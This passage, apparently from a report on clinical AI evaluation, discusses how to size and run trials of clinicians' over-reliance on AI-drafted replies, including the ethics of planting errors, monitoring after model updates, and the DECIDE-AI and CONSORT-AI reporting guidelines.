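The model trial may miss an increase in under-reliance. Suppose clinicians with AI alone make a serious error in 5 per cent of their replies to messages with sound drafts. With 36 sound drafts per clinician, the trial could reliably detect a rise to about 12 per cent, but it would miss a rise to 10 per cent about four times in ten. In 1,000 live messages, 50 of them with wrong drafts, a rise to 10 per cent would add about 48 faulty replies, while the fall in over-reliance would prevent only seven or eight.

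The trial would need about 490 clinicians per arm to detect a rise from 5 to 7 per cent, or about 170 if the correlation for this outcome were 0.05 instead of 0.2. The clinic should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot before setting the trial's size. If it can't run a trial large enough to rule out a harmful rise, it should say so in the results and not describe the cue as safe.

### Moving to live care

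If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of live consultations, a trial needs about 4,800 consultations per arm to collect 240 decisions in which the advice was wrong. That is 80 consultations for each of 60 clinicians, or less than two days' work for someone who answers 50 messages a day.

Finding the 240 wrong drafts is the hard part, because nobody knows in advance which they are and experts would have to check all 4,800. Two experts spending five minutes each on every consultation would take a total of 800 hours per arm. In the arm without AI, the AI would still have to draft advice, unseen by clinicians, for experts to review in the same way. Otherwise, nobody would know which of that arm's consultations to compare with the wrong-advice cases in the other arms.

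Harm to patients is rarer still. If one consultation in 1,000 led to serious harm and the cue halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 consultations per arm to detect the improvement, even without allowing for correlation. A live trial of ordinary size is therefore very unlikely to prove that the cue prevents harm, but it should still record harm so that the safety board can stop the trial if something goes wrong.

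Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. The Copenhagen dispatch trial randomised individual calls. This is efficient, but when the intervention is a cue such as a warning, clinicians who see it on some messages may take its absence on others as reassurance. Randomising clinicians avoids this problem, although those in different arms may still talk to each other. Training or a new workflow affects everyone who works together, so it makes more sense to randomise whole clinics for those interventions.

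That choice requires a larger trial. Suppose each clinic has ten clinicians, and decisions by different clinicians in the same clinic have a correlation of 0.05. The trial would then need about 510 wrong-advice decisions per arm instead of 240, which means 13 clinics and more than 10,000 consultations.

### Is it ethical to plant errors in live care?

Researchers could plant errors in live advice instead of searching for natural ones, but the risk to patients is hard to defend. If they planted 240 wrong drafts in each of the two AI arms, and clinicians accepted 40 per cent in one arm and 25 per cent in the other, 156 patients would receive a reply containing a planted error.

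A safer method has a precedent in breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a setting where cancer was common, they missed a much smaller share of the cancers. This suggests that an experiment in which AI errors are common may overestimate how well clinicians catch them.

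A remote service could do something similar by adding fictitious patients to the live queue. No real patient can receive the wrong reply, and the clinicians work under their normal conditions. This method may suit remote care better than a small practice where doctors know their patients. It still carries some risk, because real patients wait while clinicians answer invented ones. At two minutes each, 240 test messages would take eight hours. The service would also have to make sure a prescription for an invented patient never reaches a pharmacy.

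Another option is to plant an error in a draft to a real patient and stop the reply before it is sent if the error remains. The software would hold every reply for a minute after the clinician presses "send", so that the delay doesn't reveal which messages are tests. If the planted error were still there, the software would alert the clinician and prompt them to write a new reply. But a clinician who believed the draft might already have telephoned the patient or cancelled an appointment. And if the hold failed once in every 100 accepted errors, one or two of the 156 patients would still receive the wrong reply. Fictitious patients are therefore better, and a service that plants errors in drafts to real patients should at least exclude urgent messages.

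Clinicians also need protection, so managers shouldn't be able to use the test results to discipline them. On that condition, clinicians could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. If clinicians are told straight away that they failed a test, the tests also train them. That may be useful, but in a trial either every arm should get the same feedback or none should.

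### Will the effect last?

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues against depending on clinicians' watchfulness alone. A cue that works in a two-hour session may stop working once clinicians have seen it many times, so a live trial should measure over-reliance several times, perhaps in the first, third and sixth months, and report each result as well as the average.

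After the trial, the service could continue to send occasional test messages containing planted errors. If it sent one a month to each of 60 clinicians and they accepted 25 per cent of the errors, the monthly estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The service would therefore have to combine several months of results to notice a gradual decline.

Routine data are quicker to collect but easier to misread. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hospital quality measures in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers. A service should ask independent experts to settle a sample of disagreements before it decides whether the AI or the human was wrong.

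A successful intervention can also make an AI look less accurate. If the AI marks a message as urgent and the clinician brings the patient in early, the patient may never become seriously ill, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A manager who sees many of these might raise the threshold and lose the benefit. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons where possible to separate such effects from a real decline in accuracy. A clinic could withhold the cue from a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians for a while after launch.

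A model update can make a trial's result no longer valid. The new model may make fewer errors but different ones, or write so fluently that clinicians stop looking for errors. The cue may also miss the new model's mistakes. Before each update, the service should run the new model on a fixed set of old messages with known correct answers. At the Johns Hopkins estimate, this would cost about $44 for 1,000 messages. Experts can then examine the drafts that changed. If the new errors are of a different kind, the clinic should repeat the simulation on a smaller scale, because its earlier trial tested whether clinicians could catch the old kind.

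The service needs to decide in advance what would make it switch the AI off, and who can do so. The contract should require the vendor to tell the clinic about model updates, because unannounced updates make all of this impossible.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines cover most of the stages of live testing. DECIDE-AI applies to small early studies in live care (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). CONSORT-AI applies to randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

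DECIDE-AI gives more guidance on the people who use the AI. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained the users, how and when the advice appeared, and who made the final decision. They should also report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, whether it changed their minds, and how their performance changed with experience. Vasey and colleagues concluded that clinicians are themselves participants in such a study and might reasonably be asked for consent.

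Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the AI they used, what skills and training its users needed, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the AI's errors or explain why they did not.

A trial could satisfy both the DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines without showing how much over-reliance occurred. DECIDE-AI covers clinicians' agreement with the AI, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the advice was right. CONSORT-AI's error analysis covers the AI's mistakes, and researchers could list all of them without reporting how many the clinicians caught. Vasey and colleagues left trust out of DECIDE-AI because experts had no accepted way to measure it, and they stress that following the guideline doesn't prove a study is good.

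Researchers who test a remedy for over-reliance should therefore add a table that the guidelines don't require. For each arm, it would show the number of right and wrong final decisions, counted separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Researchers should also publish the wrong drafts so that other clinics can judge whether their own clinicians would have caught the errors.
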